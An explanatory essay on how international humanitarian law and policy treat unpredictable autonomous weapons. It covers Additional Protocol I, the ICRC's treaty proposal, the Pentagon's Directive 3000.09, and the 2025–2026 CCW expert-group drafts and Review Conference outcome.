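Suppose researchers found that, in every condition they tested, a munition made half as many wrongful attacks as soldiers did, had no shared faults, and did not lead commanders to order more attacks. Arkin would allow it. So, presumably, would anyone whose only objection is that today's systems are unreliable, the objection Amodei gave. Wallach's principle would still forbid the munition from killing people without real-time approval, so his disagreement with Arkin is moral.

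If the munition made twice as many wrongful attacks as soldiers, Arkin's argument would no longer support it, and most of his opponents would also reject it, for different reasons. The factual questions include how often these weapons err, whether their errors coincide, whether training prevents accidents, and whether a ban would drive development into secrecy. Better tests could answer some of them, but the error rate against an inventive enemy may remain uncertain until a war.

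The hardest disputes combine both kinds of disagreement. Two people may accept that machines would kill seven people a year on average instead of ten, with a small chance of 500 deaths at once, and still disagree about whether to use them. More evidence could change these estimates, but it could not settle how much worse one large disaster is than many separate deaths, or whether a death is worse when nobody can be held responsible for it.

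## How law and policy treat unpredictable weapons

Governments disagree about how much unpredictability is acceptable in autonomous weapons. No treaty deals specifically with these weapons, but existing humanitarian law applies to them (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). The most relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that more than 170 states have joined. The United States, Israel, India and Turkey have not joined, but many of the same rules bind them as *customary law*, which arises from what states consistently do and accept as obligatory.

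### Three articles of Additional Protocol I

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions does not explicitly require weapons to be predictable. Article 51 comes closest by forbidding indiscriminate attacks, which include attacks not aimed at a specific military objective, attacks with a weapon that cannot be aimed at one, and attacks with a weapon "the effects of which cannot be limited as required by this Protocol".

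The article requires a commander to limit a weapon's effects. He can often do this without foreseeing every detail, though he cannot deliberately limit effects that he cannot foresee at all. For example, if a munition will strike one of twenty tanks in an empty desert, he does not know which tank it will hit, but he knows that no civilian is within reach.

Article 51 also contains the rule of proportionality, which depends on the civilian harm an attacker may expect. The law therefore judges commanders by what they could reasonably have known, even if the attack turns out badly. Commanders cannot apply the rule if they have no basis for predicting that harm.

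Article 57 requires attackers to verify the target, keep civilian harm low and call off an unlawful attack. They must do what is "feasible", which states generally understand to mean practically possible in the circumstances.

These duties are hard to meet with a munition that chooses its own target. Before launch, the crew can verify the area and the type of target, but not the specific object the munition will strike. If they have no link to the munition, they also cannot cancel the attack. That alone does not make the launch unlawful, since gunners cannot recall a shell either. But a shell usually lands within a minute or two, and a street that was empty at launch is more likely to fill with people if the munition stays in the air for forty minutes.

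Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine, before fielding it, whether the law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". No outside body checks these reviews, and states do not have to publish them.

Unpredictability makes legal review harder. A lawyer can approve a rifle after learning what its bullets do, but she can review a munition that uses machine learning only if she knows what its software will attack. If the developers have tested the munition only over green fields, she can approve it for those conditions and withhold approval for use over snow. A software update may require another review.

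### The same weapon at sea and in a town

Most of these rules apply to individual attacks, so the same weapon can be lawful in one place and unlawful in another. One example is a loitering munition that homes in on one type of military radar, flies for 30 minutes and throws lethal fragments up to 50 metres.

Suppose a crew launches an autonomous munition with 30 minutes of fuel over a 20-kilometre square of open sea where they believe an enemy frigate is sailing. They have tracked the shipping in the region, and the nearest merchant ship is 40 kilometres from the square. At 20 knots, that ship would cover only about 18.5 kilometres before the munition ran out of fuel. The crew do not know where or when the munition will strike, but they have good reason to expect that it will hit the frigate or nothing. The launch is probably lawful, because Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires "all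 reasonable precautions" in operations at sea, and the crew have taken them.

The enemy then mounts the same type of radar on a lorry and drives it into a town. The munition identifies the radar just as reliably, and the radar is still a military objective. But the lorry might be next to an empty warehouse or a bus stop when the munition detects it. In a town with 5,000 inhabitants per square kilometre, a circle with a radius of 50 metres contains about 39 people on average, but the actual number might be anything from zero behind the warehouse to several hundred on market day.

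The commander cannot compare the radar's military value with a harm that could range from zero to several hundred deaths. If he launches anyway, he probably breaks the law, even though the weapon works properly and identifies the radar correctly.

Whether an attack is lawful depends on whether the people who launch the munition know enough about everything it might hit, not on the setting alone. The crew may be able to attack lawfully in the town if they can see that the lorry has stopped behind the warehouse and limit the flight to two minutes. The launch at sea may be unlawful if a hospital ship is sailing near the frigate.

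### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC has called since May 2021 for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons designed or used in such a way that people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain their effects. The treaty would also ban using autonomous weapons to target people. For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC proposed limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations in which armies may use them.

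ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues that a ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, combined with a requirement of predictability, would largely be a way of applying Article 51's existing rule against indiscriminate attacks. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people goes further than existing law. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk to civilians or to wounded and surrendering soldiers.

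States may need the first ban even if it mostly restates the law. In a joint appeal reported in Daily Times' *UN, Red Cross call for restrictions on 'killer robots'*, the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president wrote that without a specific agreement, states can hold different views about how the general rules apply. For example, one government's lawyers might approve the munition for use in towns while another's reject it.

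At a UN General Assembly meeting attended by officials from 96 countries in May 2025, many states called for a treaty, and most of these wanted it to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons (Human Rights Watch, *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban ‘Killer Robots’*, 2025).

The wording is harder to agree on, because "understand", "predict" and "explain" are different requirements, and a weapon can meet one but not another. A landmine is easy to explain, but its effects are hard to predict. An opaque classifier may have a predictable error rate that nobody can explain. A ban on weapons that fail any of the three requirements would cover both, but a ban on only unpredictable weapons might permit the classifier.

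The proposal gives no measure for "sufficiently" and doesn't specify whether the designer, the legal reviewer or the crew has to understand the weapon. Because it covers use as well as design, sending the munition over the valley for forty minutes might break the rule even if sending an identical one over a watched road for five minutes would comply.

The joint appeal gave an example that makes the line less clear. It called autonomous weapons controlled by machine learning unacceptably dangerous, because machine learning is "fundamentally unpredictable software which writes itself". That description fits a weapon that keeps learning during a mission better than it fits the munition over the valley, whose developers froze the trained component before launch and can measure its errors in known conditions. A government that read the example as covering frozen components too would ban many more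 weapons.

States have written precise rules for built-in safeguards before, when they could define and test the property they wanted. A 1907 treaty forbids torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing their target, and unanchored contact mines that stay dangerous for more than an hour after leaving the user's control. The CCW's amended mines protocol of 1996 limits failure rates for anti-personnel mines that armies scatter from aircraft or artillery. At most 10 percent may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and a backup must ensure that no more than 1 in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

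Testers would need to try about 3,000 mines without a failure to support a failure rate of no more than one in 1,000 at 95 percent confidence, by the rule of three. They can do this because everyone agrees on what counts as a failure. A treaty on autonomous weapons could set similar figures for timers and self-destruct mechanisms, but those figures would not show whether a crew understood what the weapon would attack.

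### The Pentagon's directive

US policy, set out in the Pentagon's 2012 Directive 3000.09, aims to minimise the risk of *unintended engagements* rather than to separate predictable weapons from unpredictable ones. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack, including unacceptable levels of collateral damage.

The directive pursues this aim mainly through testing and approval. Developers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against enemies who adapt and take countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for further instructions. Senior officials have to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive this approval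 for urgent military need, but not the legal review.

The ICRC's proposal and the directive would treat some weapons differently. Suppose a commander orders a munition to destroy any tank in the valley, and it destroys one that he did not know was there. Under the directive this is not a failure, because he intended to attack tanks. Under the ICRC's proposal, someone would still have to ask whether he could foresee the effects of striking a tank without knowing its location. Conversely, the directive requires developers to keep working on a munition that fails often, even if they can predict its failures perfectly.

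"Minimise" is also a flexible standard. It applies to all weapons, including those a ban would not cover, and gives developers a reason to keep improving them. But it sets no level of risk at which a weapon becomes unacceptable, so the officials who approve the weapon decide that. They work for the department that wants to use it, and the department can rewrite the directive without asking anyone outside the US government.

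The Pentagon last reissued the directive in January 2023. In February 2026, OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon still cited that version as the source of testing requirements for autonomous weapons.

### The expert group's drafts

The CCW's group of experts began with wording much closer to the ICRC's position than to the Pentagon's. Article 36 (2025) criticised an early version in a briefing note because it did not clearly require users to understand a weapon and its potential effects where they used it.

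The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 addressed part of this criticism. It prohibited the use of autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited", as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances, and worded this prohibition as an obligation. It also recommended that states "should" ensure that the people responsible for a weapon's use can adequately anticipate and control its effects, which they could do by limiting the types of target and the duration, area and number of attacks.

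That draft did not contain the words "predictable" or "reliable". Participants at a January consultation pointed out the gap (Acheson 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*), and later versions included the words. The ICRC says the July draft required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable, and also covered traceability and explainability. Mexico welcomed the addition and wanted tests to reflect the unpredictability of real combat, according to an automatic United Nations transcript.

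On 3 September, with a day and a half left, the chair presented a revised draft. He had removed a paragraph on manufacturing and related issues because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language and he feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he had also changed a sentence to ensure only that people *can* understand the weapon because, he said, understanding itself is difficult to ensure.

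This small change matters in practice because a well-written manual may make it possible to understand a munition even if the crew who launch it have never opened the manual. The December draft had recommended that states ensure people do understand the weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects.

The chair kept some disputed terms in the same paragraph and added clarifications. He acknowledged that some delegations did not consider them agreed concepts in humanitarian law, but said the paragraph was very important to many others. Switzerland and Brazil warned that further deletions would upset the compromise. The US delegate considered the draft a sound basis for further work, but wanted it to state legal principles accurately and clearly label anything that was not law.

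### What the final report kept and what it lost

The group adopted its final report by consensus. The official date is 4 September 2026, but the chair stopped the clock that evening and delegates finished in the early hours of 5 September. UNODA lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls the result "significantly watered down" and reports that the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability are gone. Brazil, Norway, Ireland and Cuba made similar complaints a few days later, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The table compares the December draft with the final report as the chair, delegations and campaigners described it:

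| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Final report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention | Kept, with the emphasis on what a system is capable of |
| Weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires | Use prohibited | Prohibition dropped |
| Foreseeing effects | Users should be able to anticipate and control them adequately | People can understand the use and anticipated effects |
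| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Control and human judgement, with less practical guidance |
| Changes the weapon makes to its own mission | No significant change without human intervention | Left out |
| Legal review after a modification | Recommended | Left out |
| Design and development | Covered | References deleted |
| Ethical considerations | Included | Deleted |
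| Human responsibility | Machines cannot take it over | Kept |

Delegations did not agree on how serious these losses were. Cuba complained that the prohibitions had been removed, while France and Spain said that the report still combines prohibitions with regulations. The ICRC's delegate said that the ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons had enjoyed broad support but had been dropped. Brazil said that earlier versions had contained clear language on prohibitions. It also claimed that every earlier version had referred to reliability and predictability, which is not true of the December draft.

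The deletions do not make unpredictable weapons lawful. The report is not binding, and Panama stressed that nobody may interpret it as incompatible with existing obligations, including the rule against indiscriminate attacks. A commander who launches the radar-hunting munition into a crowded town is in the same legal position as before. The deletions matter mainly for the engineers and officials who act before him, who would have been asked to make the weapon predictable and to review it again after an update.

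Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on the changes. The news agency Report gives more detail in *WP: Россия и США отказались в ООН от требования о контроле над военным ИИ* (2026), a Russian-language summary of a Washington Post article. Delegates from the two countries reportedly struck out the words "predictably" and "reliably", along with a requirement that, before an attack, a human recheck targets chosen by an algorithm. Each team had about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many as any other state's. The talks took place with the UN's cameras off and no civil society observers present. The account relies partly on unnamed sources, and neither government answered the newspaper's questions.

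Turkey joined the consensus with reservations. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, it said that the report creates no new obligations, that references to human control do not require constant direct control, and that the group's work should not become a step towards a treaty.

### The November conference

The report then went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed starting negotiations on new rules. Human Rights Watch reported that campaigners wanted the conference to set a one-year deadline for negotiating a protocol.

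By September, 70 of the 128 parties had expressed support for negotiations. This was not enough, because the CCW decides by consensus and a single party can block a proposal.

The talks ended on 21 November. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The parties instead agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus over two years. The group of experts will also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol, according to Anews.

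Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding instrument was still possible. A precedent supports her. In 2002 the parties told a group of experts to negotiate an "instrument" on unexploded munitions left behind after wars, and a year later they adopted a binding protocol. But that mandate, unlike the current one, contained the word "negotiate", and no major military power was opposing new rules as strongly as today.

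Accounts of the conference agree that Russia resisted a treaty but differ on the American role. Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, describes both the United States and Russia as opponents of binding rules. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian article based on The Guardian's reporting, describes the United States as reluctant to accept a binding treaty. The article adds that diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but credited the Americans with looking for a compromise.

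### What the parties want

Russia holds that existing law is enough. At the September meeting to prepare the conference, the Russian delegate said that humanitarian law applies fully to weapons that use artificial intelligence. He called human control important for complying with that law, but wanted each state to decide the forms and methods of that control. He also wanted the group of experts to remain a forum for discussion, and called talks outside the CCW counterproductive.

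The United States prefers to work out how existing law applies to these weapons and what states should do to follow it. Its delegate asked for a mandate of several years, with subgroups on legal and technical questions, and for voluntary exchanges about national practice. He named the review of modified weapons as an issue that needed more time. In 2025 the United States had argued that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was not itself a legal requirement (Varella 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*).

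Russia sees no need for additional restrictions, whereas the United States accepts more detailed guidance as long as nobody presents new demands as existing law. The American objection is somewhat persuasive against the word "predictability", which does not appear in Article 51, but less persuasive against the deleted ban in the December draft, because that ban referred to existing requirements of humanitarian law.

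The states that seek a treaty say more discussion will not settle the remaining disputes. Austria warned that without common rules, different national interpretations could undermine the law. Mexico wanted better guarantees of predictability. Norway said states had yet to determine the limits of acceptable autonomy, and proposed to resolve this in negotiations that could produce guidelines as well as binding rules.

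Singapore's delegate argued that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable autonomous weapons stayed outside it. Supporters of a treaty can answer that a ban may still influence states that have not signed it, but this concern explains why some governments prefer a weaker text that Russia and the United States accept.

The ICRC regretted that the conference did not agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. It noted that 163 states had voted for a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee in October. It still wants the treaty it proposed in 2021. In its August working paper, it also asked states to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, which would exclude civilian vehicles borrowed for military use.
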